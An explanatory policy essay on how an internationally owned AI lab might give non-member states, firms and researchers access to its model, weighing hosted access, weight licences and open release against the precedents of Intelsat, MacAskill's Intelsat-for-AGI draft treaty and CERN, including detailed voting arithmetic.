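# Granting non-member states, firms and researchers access to an internationally developed AI model

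## The joint lab, its outsiders and the ways to give them access

A joint lab is a laboratory that several governments own or direct together and that builds a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The governments that vote in the lab's governing body are its member states. Any state, firm or researcher with no part in the lab is an outsider.

The case for a joint lab starts with cost. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that a leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, when the computing cluster for it will cost $20.6 billion. They warn that their method is unreliable. They also estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They propose a partnership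 of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have the researchers and data but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone.

Other proposals differ on who would take part or benefit. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the large Western AI companies, and leaves China out because of the risk of espionage. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an exclusive consortium whose benefits go to its member countries. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) calls for an "Airbus for AI", a public-private lab that would train base models and give them away as infrastructure.

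No joint lab is operating yet, and Abecassis and colleagues found no direct precedent for one. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes it as a public-private venture in sovereign AI research, while Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls it a joint lab for frontier models. According to Libnanews's *Intelligence artificielle*, a consortium of the states is to be the shareholder of a non-profit company that will hire the researchers, choose the projects and allocate computing time. The first phase should draw on more than €1 billion in money, computing time and engineering help. The founders mention models of the physical world, simulation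 and new learning methods, so it is unclear whether EFAI will train a frontier model of the usual kind. Neither the consortium nor the company exists yet, and operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027. The founders have not said on what terms the lab will publish its models or their parameters. According to Libnanews, those terms will determine what universities and firms outside the project can reuse.

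### Why outsiders would ask

The wish to escape dependence on foreign suppliers drives most of these plans. Abecassis and colleagues warn that when a state buys its AI from abroad, the supplier can restrict, degrade or end the service, and can copy sensitive data that passes through the model. A state that refuses to buy falls behind in productivity and defence. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) describes the same exposure for middle powers, whose economic and political systems would come to depend on decisions made elsewhere. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the Paris conference that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

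A joint lab would reduce this dependence for its members but not for outsiders, who would have one more supplier to ask for access. A neighbouring government might want the model for its hospitals, and a software firm might want to build products on it.

Testers would also want access. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. If governments turn that call into law, some requests to test the lab's model will be legally binding.

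How much the members owe outsiders is unsettled. Belfield gives two grounds for sharing. The first is fairness, since everyone bears some of the risk of AI development and so has a claim on the benefits. The second is exchange, as in the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries that supply genetic resources receive a share of what others make from them. He leaves open what poorer countries could offer an AI project, but suggests that the public data used in training may resemble a genetic resource.

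### Weights and the four forms of access

Requests for "access" can mean very different things, depending mostly on who ends up with the weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together determine how it behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, describes them as the product of a very resource-intensive training process. Copying them takes almost no resources by comparison. Whoever has them can run the model on their own machines and can fine-tune it, that is, train it further on new data. Fine-tuning can remove the developer's safeguards, sometimes by accident. The report cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small changes, and it notes that standard tests often miss such damage.

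Evaluation access lets outsiders test the model, often before release and sometimes with its safeguards off, to find out what it could do if misused. Belfield expects independent testers such as the government AI safety institutes to need structured access, meaning controlled use through an interface, and perhaps the weights as well. The lab keeps most control if the testers work in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which, as Özcan and colleagues explain, researchers can work with a model without direct access to the raw weights. The lab can then log what happens and close the session. It would normally receive only the findings in return. The lab can easily end the access, but a tester who has found a way round the safeguards will still know it.

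With hosted access, the lab runs the model on its own servers, and the outsider's software sends it requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The lab can charge for each use. Subject to its contracts and privacy law, it can also record or refuse requests, block a customer or shut down the service. Belfield lists tighter information security and a lower risk of theft or misuse as the advantages of serving everyone from one central point. The lab can stop future use, but it cannot take back answers it has already delivered, and a customer could use a large number of them to train an imitation.

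Abecassis and colleagues fear a foreign supplier having that kind of off switch. They worry most about public services, because citizens cannot opt out of the tax office, whereas a private firm can change supplier. Hosted access therefore suits the lab better than it suits an outside government, so a government with money and engineers may ask for its own copy of the model.

A weight licence meets that request by letting a named party hold the model's weights and run them on stated terms. Belfield proposes that a licensed company or public agency in each participating country receive the weights over a secure channel, fine-tune them for local purposes and offer API access domestically. Running the model nearer its users can also cut delay. He compares the lab to a uranium enrichment plant that ships low-enriched fuel to power stations, and concludes that licensees would likewise need inspection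 to ensure they neither copy the model nor fine-tune it into something dangerous. Extending the scheme to non-members would be harder, because they have made none of the commitments that come with membership.

With a weight licence, the lab can charge a fee, require audits and reserve the right to terminate. But it can no longer observe the model directly or switch it off. If the lab terminates the licence, the licensee must delete the file, and the lab has to trust that no copy survives. Özcan and colleagues mention encryption schemes that would let only authorised users alter a model, but describe them as early-stage. They also propose a narrower licence for research, under which only credentialled researchers may download a high-risk model, much as the UK Biobank vets the scientists who use its medical data.

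Open release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. It gives outsiders the most freedom and the lab the least control. Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall a published model, because others can copy and redistribute it indefinitely. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta forbade military use of its open models, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted them anyway. The developer earns no usage fees, although it may gain indirectly from demand for its other products or from the flaws that outsiders find. This loss of control would be acceptable for the lab in the Taipei Times piece, which would build the model in order to give it away.

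| Form of access | What the outsider can do | What the lab can see or switch off | What the lab can earn | Can the lab undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation access | Test the model, sometimes with safeguards off | Nearly everything, if testing runs on its own machines | Usually only the findings | It can end the access; testers keep what they learnt |
| Hosted access | Send requests and use the answers | Requests, within contract and law; it can block a user or stop the service | Fees for use | Yes for future use; answers already delivered stay out |
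| Weight licence | Run the model independently and fine-tune it | Only what audits and reports reveal; no off switch | Licence fees | On paper; it cannot be sure that every copy is gone |
| Open release | Download, run, alter and pass on the model | Nothing | No fee for use; perhaps indirect gains | No |

The order in which a lab offers different kinds of access affects planning as well as risk. A lab that starts with hosted access can still publish the weights a year later, but once it has published them it can no longer use hosting to control access.

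### Who decides inside the lab

The founders of a joint lab would have to sort such choices into reserved decisions, which require a vote of the member states, and delegated decisions, which management may take alone within rules the member states have set. Members might, for instance, reserve any decision to release the model openly but let the director sign hosting contracts with customers in an agreed list of countries. The drafting of these rules matters because one broad rule can turn hundreds of later requests into routine administrative work.

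Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice between licensing, central hosting and open release to the founding members, and assume licensing only for illustration. The draft known as Intelsat for AGI, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), puts both deployment and the release of weights among its "major" decisions (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all economically useful work). One argument for reserving irreversible steps for major decisions is that a member that objects afterwards has no remedy. The argument against is delay. Abecassis and colleagues want appointed leaders to have operational autonomy because lengthy consensus procedures have slowed earlier multinational projects.

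The effect of reserving a decision depends on the voting rule. For example, an imagined lab might have five members, A to E, with 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 percent of the votes.

- Simple majority means more than half of the votes: A and D carry a proposal with 52 percent.
- A weighted supermajority sets a higher bar, here two-thirds: A and B fail with 65 percent, and succeed with 73 once E joins them.
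- Unanimity requires everyone's consent: E, with 8 percent, can stop the other 92.

Real statutes mix these rules. The *TESLA Technical Design Report Part I*, the 2001 plan for a particle collider that its designers hoped to build as an international project, describes the rules of the ESRF, a jointly owned European research facility. A simple majority there requires at least half of the shares, and no more than half of the partners, each with one vote, may oppose. Under that rule A and D would lose if B, C and E voted against them, because three of the five partners would be opposed. "Unanimity" at the ESRF requires two-thirds of the shares and no opposing votes, so A, B and E could pass a proposal if C and D abstained. The TESLA planners thought smaller partners would not identify with the project without this sort of protection.

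Abecassis and colleagues argue in their memo that a group of states with differing interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold the technology from everyone else. That is plausible if the group decides by simple majority, since members who favour sharing can outvote those who do not, but it fails if decisions must be unanimous, because one member can then refuse an outsider.

Belfield doubts that formal votes would matter much in an American-led project. Consensus, one vote per state and voting by contribution all risk gridlock or Washington being outvoted, so he expects the American government to consult its partners but make the decisions itself. The partners' influence would come from the terms they negotiate before joining and from the threat to leave.

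### The host country's licence

The lab must follow its host country's laws as well as its own votes. Under export control law, the government lists sensitive goods and technologies, and anyone who wants to send a listed item abroad must obtain an export licence. Many of these items are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. A listed item may be a machine, a drawing sent by e-mail or, if the government chooses to include it, a file of model weights.

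American law goes further. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to show a controlled design to a visiting Brazilian colleague. Foreigners with permanent residence are exempt.

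This rule would apply to a joint lab from its first day if the lab were in the United States and handled controlled technology, because many of its staff would be foreigners there. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States, with the American national security community running their security. Abecassis and colleagues prefer a few core facilities spread among the members, which would make several countries' export laws apply.

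Export law fits some of the four forms of access better than others. Licensing weights to a foreign firm resembles an ordinary export, because a named recipient abroad obtains a copy. Hosted access gives foreign users the model's answers but not its weights, so a government that wants to control it may need a specific rule. Governments do intervene in access to finished models, as the American order of June 2026 on access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. American export rules have traditionally excluded published information, so older export law may hardly apply to open release, which no lab can reverse.

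This suggests that the member states' vote and the host country's export licence are separate permissions, and that an outsider may need both. The hypothesis can be tested against existing joint enterprises. Suppose E hosts the imagined lab's only data centre. The other four members could approve a weight licence by 92 percent to 8, well above two-thirds, and E's licensing office could still block the export of the weights. The hypothesis would fail if the host had agreed by treaty to license whatever the members approve, because the members' vote would then be enough.

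## Intelsat and the AGI project modelled on it

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, was a jointly owned enterprise that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. It sold capacity to both members and outsiders, under agreements that specified who set the terms. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill used it as the model for a joint lab that would build AGI. He kept its weighted voting but left out most of its rules on access, so an outsider would be in a much weaker position with the lab than it was with Intelsat.

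### How the members shared control

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, which later published MacAskill's plan, traces Intelsat to the Kennedy administration. The administration wanted a quick success in the space race and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees among its fifteen directors, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements establishing Intelsat in 1964. Its first satellite, Early Bird, was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent.

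Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each member used the system, which the founders at first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on newcomers' votes kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%. On fourteen important matters, it also needed 12.5% from its partners. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could then decide these matters without European votes.

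In return the Americans promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, reproduced in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), dates from August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. It gave each member government one vote in an Assembly of Parties. The investors, which were either governments or the telephone organisations they had chosen, also had one vote each in a Meeting of Signatories. Both bodies needed a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions. A Board of Governors with about twenty members, plus a few seats for regional groups, ran the business by weighted vote, and a director general carried out its policies.

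The Board's voting rule kept any one country from dominating. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed either four or more governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. A country with 40% therefore needed at least three allies to pass a proposal. It also needed three to block one, because with fewer, the other governors could pass it by the second route.

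### Buying service from outside

Intelsat owned the satellites, and its customers built the earth stations, the ground antennas that sent and received the signals. A customer needed an allotment of satellite capacity and Intelsat's approval for its earth station. In a member state, the local signatory applied for both. The companion Operating Agreement let an authorised telecommunications body in any other territory apply directly. Malta's foreign ministry publishes it with the main text as *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971).

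Article V of Intelsat's main agreement required the same rate for all applicants for each type of use. The charges covered running costs, repayment of the members' investment and a return on that investment. An operator in a non-member state therefore paid the same rate as the telephone service of a member state such as France, but received none of the return.

| Matter | Who decided | Position of an outsider |
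|---|---|---|
| General rules on earth stations, capacity and charges | Meeting of Signatories, on the Board's recommendation; the Assembly reviewed the rules for discrimination | Charges had to be non-discriminatory |
| The charges themselves | Board of Governors | Same rate as members for the same use |
| Criteria for approving earth stations | Board of Governors, within the general rules | Could apply directly |
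| Terms of access for operators outside the member states | Board of Governors, within the general rules | Terms had to respect the equal rate |
| Specialised services, such as navigation or direct broadcasting | Assembly of Parties | Available on request, but never for military purposes |
| Policy on inventions and technical information | Board of Governors, within the Operating Agreement | No right to receive any |
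| Formal relations with a non-member state | Assembly of Parties | Depended on a two-thirds vote |

Intelsat's members kept its technology for themselves, and using the satellites gave outsiders no right to it. Under Article 17 of the Operating Agreement, Intelsat secured the right to share inventions and technical information from its development work with signatories and anyone else within a member state's jurisdiction. These recipients could use the material free of charge with Intelsat's satellites and on fair commercial terms for other purposes.

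In a joint lab, hosted access would correspond to Intelsat's satellite service and a weight licence to its technical information. The comparison is loose because weights, unlike engineering drawings, are a finished product. Still, Intelsat opened the service to everyone at one price and shared the technical information only with members, and it did both by general rule. The Board handled applications under rules the signatories had approved, so no government had to vote on whether a particular operator could lease a circuit. A customer outside the membership could complain through the Board to the Meeting of Signatories.

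A non-member state that wanted more could usually join Intelsat. Any state in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could sign or accede, and the minimum investment share was 0.05%. Politics also affected membership. According to the United Nations text, the Republic of China, the government in Taipei, withdrew effective December 1976, and China joined in August 1977.

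### Symphonie and the American rockets

Members could also put up satellites of their own, but Article XIV required them to consult Intelsat first. A member that planned a separate international service had to submit its plans to the Assembly. Within six months the Assembly would judge whether the new satellites were technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether they threatened "significant economic harm" to the global system, but it could only make recommendations. The rule did not cover satellites used solely for national security.

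France had pressed for this right because it was already building a rival. The CIA's declassified memorandum *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) dates the project to June 1967, when France and West Germany merged their satellite programmes and agreed to share costs and contracts equally. Belgium later took a 4% share. Each of the two satellites was to carry two television channels or several hundred telephone channels and cover Europe, most of Africa, the Near East and parts of the Americas. The CIA thought the partners wanted a stronger aerospace industry, a bigger share of Intelsat's contracts and more political weight with the superpowers and poorer countries. A French account of the project, AAAR (2014), presents Symphonie as an example of the regional networks with which France tried to counter American dominance of Intelsat.

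The United States had wanted a single global system. It argued on economic grounds that regional networks would draw traffic away from Intelsat, which had to cover its own costs, while governments could subsidise their own satellites. The members settled on the test of significant economic harm, but they did not agree on what counted as significant harm or as a region. France argued that a region could be defined by shared history and language, which would have let France serve French-speaking Africa.

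Symphonie also needed a rocket, and its designers planned to use the Europa II, from the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO). They dropped one of the satellite's three transmitting antennas to stay within the rocket's weight limit of about 400 pounds. By December 1970 no Europa rocket had put a payload into orbit. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* recounts that the Europa programme then failed and the partners turned to the Americans for a launch.

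American launch help came with conditions tied to Intelsat. U.S. State Department records describe an offer to Théo Lefèvre, the Belgian minister who led the European side of the talks. The United States would launch satellites for any peaceful purpose consistent with relevant international agreements, including Intelsat's. If Intelsat reviewed a system under the draft of Article XIV, the United States would launch it unless Intelsat made a negative finding, regardless of how the United States itself had voted. A later version of the offer covered international telecommunications satellites for which Intelsat had made a favourable recommendation.

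The change in wording matters because the Assembly needed a two-thirds majority for any substantive decision. Suppose 30 states vote on a European satellite. Opponents need 20 votes to stop the launch if only a negative finding can block it, but only 11 if the launch requires a favourable recommendation.

According to the usual account, the United States agreed to launch Symphonie only if its owners gave up commercial use, which convinced Europe to build its own rocket, Ariane. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, a company history, describes a "catch" that drove European decisions in space for years afterwards. *Symphonie 1*, a data sheet on the satellite's engines, lists it as an experimental telecommunications satellite launched on an American Delta rocket on 19 December 1974.

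But the final terms for launching Symphonie cannot have caused Europe's decision to build Ariane. European ministers made that decision in July 1973, and the three governments settled the launch eleven months later, in an exchange of notes on 21 and 24 June 1974 (*Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites*, 1974). Europe had also been trying to build a launcher since before the Symphonie project existed. The experimental label did not come only from the United States either. According to the CIA, the French and German governments first called Symphonie experimental themselves, to qualify for American technical help, while French officials privately described it as the first stage of an operational system.

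Venditti (2019) offers a rival explanation for Ariane, that European countries had serious difficulty competing in a market the Americans dominated unless they pooled their resources. That would have been a reason to build the rocket even if Washington had launched every satellite without conditions. Symphonie probably still strengthened the case for a European rocket among governments that already had industrial reasons to want one. European ministers knew by 1973 that American help depended on Intelsat's findings, and France and West Germany had failed to buy several important satellite parts from American manufacturers in 1970.

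According to Swope and Songer's *What Can We Learn from Ariane for Future Space Partnerships* (2024), critics called the Ariane project unnecessary and expensive, but its rockets went on to dominate the commercial launch market for a quarter of a century. Intelsat became a customer, and by 2013 Arianespace, the company that sells the launches, had a contract to launch its 52nd, 53rd and 54th Intelsat satellites.

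France and West Germany belonged to Intelsat throughout, but they still depended on the United States for a launch, which it chose to make conditional on a favourable view from their fellow members. Members of a joint AI lab could face the same problem if they had votes but one government controlled the data centres.

### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill published his plan as a note for Forethought, with a draft treaty in plain English as an appendix. He included specifics that he warned were almost certainly wrong, so that others could criticise something concrete. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, much as Intelsat hired contractors to build satellites, and would own the resulting models.

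Nine countries would found the project. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because the semiconductor industry depends on them. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, although Taiwan and China could both join later. Other governments could join by buying equity and accepting the rules. So could companies, though the draft treaty admits only those worth more than $1 trillion. Membership would be open by default, because refusing a willing applicant would count as a major decision under the treaty.

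The equity divides as follows:

- The United States holds 52%.
- The other eight founders hold 15% between them.
- Countries in good standing share 10%. Half goes to them in equal parts, and the other half in proportion to population.
- Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23% in stages.

For a small country, the good-standing share would be a tiny percentage. If 150 countries qualified, each would receive 0.033% from the equal half, and a country with 2% of the group's population would receive another 0.1%. But MacAskill expects enormous profits, so even 0.1% of the earnings from AGI could be a large sum.

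Every member would have to agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a training run) without the project's approval. It would also have to accept oversight to check that any such model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved.

The requirements for good standing extend this limit to countries that never join. A non-member must verifiably not have tried to train a model above the threshold without permission, and must not have launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return it receives a share of the profits, the right to trade in products that AI develops, a fair share of newly valuable resources and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. A country that loses good standing loses these benefits and is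 cut out of AI-related trade. Intelsat's agreement imposed no comparable duty on non-members, which could launch their own satellites and still lease capacity on Intelsat's.

MacAskill does not make clear whether a government is responsible for what its companies do. The test in the draft treaty is whether countries have "themselves" tried to train such a model. Read narrowly, this could leave a state in good standing after one of its private laboratories broke the limit, while on a wider reading a whole population could lose access because of one firm.

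The note's summary and draft treaty also differ on the access a country in good standing gets. The summary promises "cheap restricted API access", but the draft treaty offers only the "ability to purchase API access" to models that the project has chosen to make "open-access". If "open-access" means that the weights are published, this right adds little, because anyone could run the models without the project. If it means that the models are on general sale, a country in good standing may buy what other customers can buy, at whatever price the project sets. The draft has no price cap and nothing like Intelsat's rule of equal rates.

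### Which decisions need two-thirds

In the draft treaty these are major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes:

- which company or companies develop the AGI;
- limits on the model's constitution, the document that describes how it should behave, for example to prevent loyalty to one country;
- when to deploy a model;
- when to release a model's weights;
- whether to hand intellectual property, and the ability to commercialise it, to private companies;
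- whether to exclude a willing applicant from membership;
- whether a non-member is in good standing;
- amendments to the treaty, and enforcement of the project's agreements.

The members must also adopt by supermajority a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety rules for developing more capable models. A simple majority decides everything else. That would include prices, the choice of individual customers and evaluation access, since none of these is on the list of supermajority decisions. The United States would have a simple majority by itself.

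The members would therefore decide by a two-thirds vote when to put a model on sale, but the United States alone could decide who may buy it, at what price, and whether a foreign university may test it before release. The preamble to the draft treaty defines a safe model as one that has gone through extensive testing, but does not specify who should do the testing or whether outsiders may take part.

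It is less clear which voting rule applies to licences for the weights. The clause on "when to release the weights" might cover any transfer outside the project or only publication to everyone. The clause on intellectual property covers private companies and does not mention governments. If the members read both clauses narrowly, a simple majority could give another government a copy of the model.

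MacAskill's main text includes a technical safeguard that could prevent this. If it proves feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide parts among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. His example is Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a key into pieces and requires a set number of them to rebuild it. Six of the nine founders would then have to take part in any decryption, whatever the treaty required. The note does not explain how the project would serve customers every day from weights encrypted this way, and the draft treaty omits the safeguard.

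The draft also does not say whether a country is in good standing when the vote falls short of two-thirds, a gap similar to the one in the two American launch offers. If a country needs a positive finding to enter good standing, the United States can keep it out alone, because the other votes add up to only 48%. If a country remains in good standing until the members find against it, the United States can protect it alone. The drafters would have to choose a default, which would determine whether Washington alone could exclude an applicant it dislikes.

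### Counting the votes

MacAskill's main text requires a major decision to have more than two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds (six) of the nine founding members. The draft treaty, which is supposed to spell out the same proposal in more detail, omits the requirement for founding members' agreement. This is probably an oversight, but on some readings it would let the United States pass major decisions alone.

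Companies can buy equity but cannot vote, and the draft does not specify whether their shares count towards the total used to calculate a two-thirds majority. If they do, the United States, with 52 of 100 points, always needs another 14.7 from other countries to reach 66.7. If only voting equity counts, every share a company buys increases the American share of the vote. If companies bought all 23%, countries would hold 77 points, and the American 52 would be 67.5% of the vote, enough for a two-thirds majority without any other country.

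The draft also leaves unclear whether countries in good standing may vote. It makes votes proportional to equity, which these countries hold, but lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit for members. The table shows the results if only voting equity counts.

| Who can vote | Voting points in total | American share | Can the United States pass a two-thirds vote alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
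| Good-standing countries vote; countries buy all 23% | 100 | 52.0% | No, it needs 14.7 more points |
| Good-standing countries vote; companies buy all 23% | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Good-standing countries do not vote; countries buy all 23% | 90 | 57.8% | No, it needs 8 more points |
| Good-standing countries do not vote; companies buy all 23% | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

In the second row, the United States reaches two-thirds only if companies buy at least 22 of the 23 points on offer, because it has exactly two-thirds when there are 78 voting points. If other countries bought just 2 points, it would fall short. But if good-standing countries cannot vote, companies need to buy only 12 points to give the United States two-thirds on its own.

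The same thing could happen before any company invests. The project would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. If unsold shares do not count in votes, the founders and the good-standing countries would hold all 77 voting points on the first day, and the United States would again have 67.5%. It could then choose the developer, approve the first deployment and release the weights before any new member joins.

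Requiring six founders to agree removes the problem in every row, because Washington would always need five of the other eight. It also lets any four of those eight stop an open release, even though all eight together hold only 15% of the equity. MacAskill does not say how the eight would split that 15%, and only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the board, so New Zealand might have no governor and still count as one founder in nine.

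Without the founders' rule, the draft treaty would favour Washington more than the interim agreements of 1964 did. Under those agreements, the United States began with a larger share, 60.1%, but always needed other members' support for important decisions. Under the 1971 agreement, it needed the support of at least three other governors even to set a price, because the Board applied the same voting rule to every substantive question.

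### Objections and replies

Some critics will object that a leased telephone circuit gives a hostile government little extra power, whereas access to AGI could help it plan attacks or design weapons, so selling access to everyone might be reckless. Forethought accepted in 2025 that AGI would matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did, and noted that American arms-export rules had made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military systems. It proposed giving a small founding group full access to the technology and a wider group more limited access. This resembles Intelsat's separation of the service from the knowledge behind it, and supports MacAskill's word "restricted". But the risk of misuse is no reason to leave out a rule on prices, since the project could refuse dangerous requests from everyone and still charge every customer the same rate.

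Charging equal prices eventually lost Intelsat revenue. When other satellite systems and fibre-optic cables began to compete for its customers in rich countries, it had to cut prices there, and its rule against price discrimination forced the same cuts in poorer countries, where it could have charged much more. Forethought lists this among the reasons why developed countries stopped supporting the organisation, which its members privatised in 2001. A joint lab might therefore prefer to negotiate each contract. But outsiders would most need the protection of equal prices while the lab had no competitors, because a price that nobody could afford would amount to a refusal. The United States could set such a price by simple majority, whereas it would need a two-thirds vote to remove a country from good standing.

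The most obvious objection is to the American majority. MacAskill concedes that his list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI. He expects the realistic alternative to be American domination, through either private companies or a government project, and thinks the United States would never join on terms that gave it less influence. Simple majorities also make decisions faster. These are reasonable grounds for giving the United States 52% of the votes, but weaker grounds for treating prices and the choice of customers as routine business. The founders could approve a price formula and a list of eligible countries once, when they vote to deploy a model, and leave the individual contracts to management.

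MacAskill would also put half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches that shut the data centres down. The switches are meant to stop Washington from seizing the project, but they would also affect outsiders. If any one founder could use them alone, any of nine governments could cut off part or all of the service to a hospital abroad that relied on hosted access. He mentions a milder version, which he thinks Washington might find easier to accept, in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own.

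Outsiders might also refuse the bargain. Europe's governments had seats and votes in Intelsat, and some of them still paid for their own Symphonie satellites. Countries in good standing would have less say in the AGI project, and they would lose access to its model if they trained their own above the threshold. MacAskill sees the benefits as an incentive to meet minimal safety standards and not to steal the weights or race. That may work for countries with no hope of building a frontier model. A large state that could train one might prefer independence to hosted access on terms set in Washington. France made that choice with satellites, even though it had far more influence over Intelsat than such a state would have over the project.

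Intelsat's history gives some reason to think that members who accept unequal terms can improve them later. The Europeans accepted American control in 1964 because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later, and within nine years they had the 40% limit. MacAskill's treaty is also interim. Its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But Forethought's 2025 study warns that the United States may be less willing to give up future influence if its lead is growing. Five years after AGI, the other founders might have less bargaining power than at the start.

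## CERN and the European plan for a CERN for AI

Belfield notes that people often call a joint AI lab a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's founding treaty requires it to make its results available to everyone, while its member states decide which outside institutions may work on its machines. The Centre for Future Generations has written a detailed plan for a European "CERN for AI". Its members would have the same control as CERN's, but the lab would publish its models only while they seemed safe enough.

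### Open results, controlled machines

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) forbids work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its experimental and theoretical results or make them "generally available". This duty has no exception for particular countries, so a physicist from a country that has never funded CERN can read the same results as one from a founding member. Amending the convention requires written acceptance from every member state, so any one government can block the duty's removal.

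The convention leaves CERN's Council to decide who may work at the laboratory. Each member state has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of those voting. Admitting a new state requires a unanimous vote of all the members, so one government can keep a country from joining. Cooperation with outside organisations and institutions (apart from UNESCO, with which CERN must cooperate) needs the votes of two-thirds of all the members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In December 2023, when CERN had 23 members, approving cooperation with an outside institution took 16 votes, so eight governments could block it.

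The Council approves general conditions for the people it invites to work at CERN rather than voting on each visitor, and the director-general has authority over them once they are there. A scientist quoted in The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) put the number of outsiders who come under such arrangements at about 12,000 researchers from more than 110 countries.

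The convention requires members to make it easier for people and scientific information to move between them, but each member keeps its own immigration law and may withhold information if sharing it would harm its security. A host state could therefore refuse a visa to a researcher the Council had welcomed. CERN signs a separate agreement with each host on their "special relations", and a joint AI lab could use the same kind of agreement to secure the host's promise on export licences.

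### The end of cooperation with Russia and Belarus

Russia was never a member of CERN, but its ties with the laboratory went back to Soviet times. It helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, and its scientists worked on the four largest experiments there under an international cooperation agreement between CERN and the Russian government. Belarus also had a cooperation agreement with CERN.

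After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). In June the CERN Council (2022) declared that it intended to end the Russian agreement when it expired, but left itself free to reconsider. CERN later explained that these agreements run for five years and renew automatically for another five unless one side gives written notice at least six months ahead. The Council took the final decision on 15 December 2023, twelve days before the deadline for giving notice to Belarus.

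CERN Council's official record, *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023), gives the dates on which cooperation would end, 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia, but no vote count. The only published count comes from The Geneva Observer, which relied on anonymous sources. It reported that seventeen members voted to end the agreements in a secret ballot requiring a two-thirds majority, while Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. France voted with the majority, so the two host countries, France and Switzerland, took different positions.

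If the proposal needed two-thirds of all 23 members, as cooperation in general does, it passed with only one vote to spare, although the newspaper called the majority overwhelming. Two more abstentions would have left it with 15 votes, and the agreements would have renewed automatically for five years. Eight hesitant governments could therefore have kept Russia in, whereas they could have put it out if the agreements had lapsed without a Council vote to renew them. A joint lab will face the same drafting choice in every contract for hosted access, and automatic renewal would make a customer abroad much safer.

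In August 2023 CERN told its Council in confidence that about 850 Russian and Belarusian scientists were working with it, down from about 1,000 when the war began, according to The Geneva Observer. CERN was letting these scientists change their affiliation, and by the time of the vote about 500 remained. Management had told the Council that 55 of them were "mission critical" for running the collider. In late December about 20 scientists who might not want to return to Russia were still looking for a new employer.

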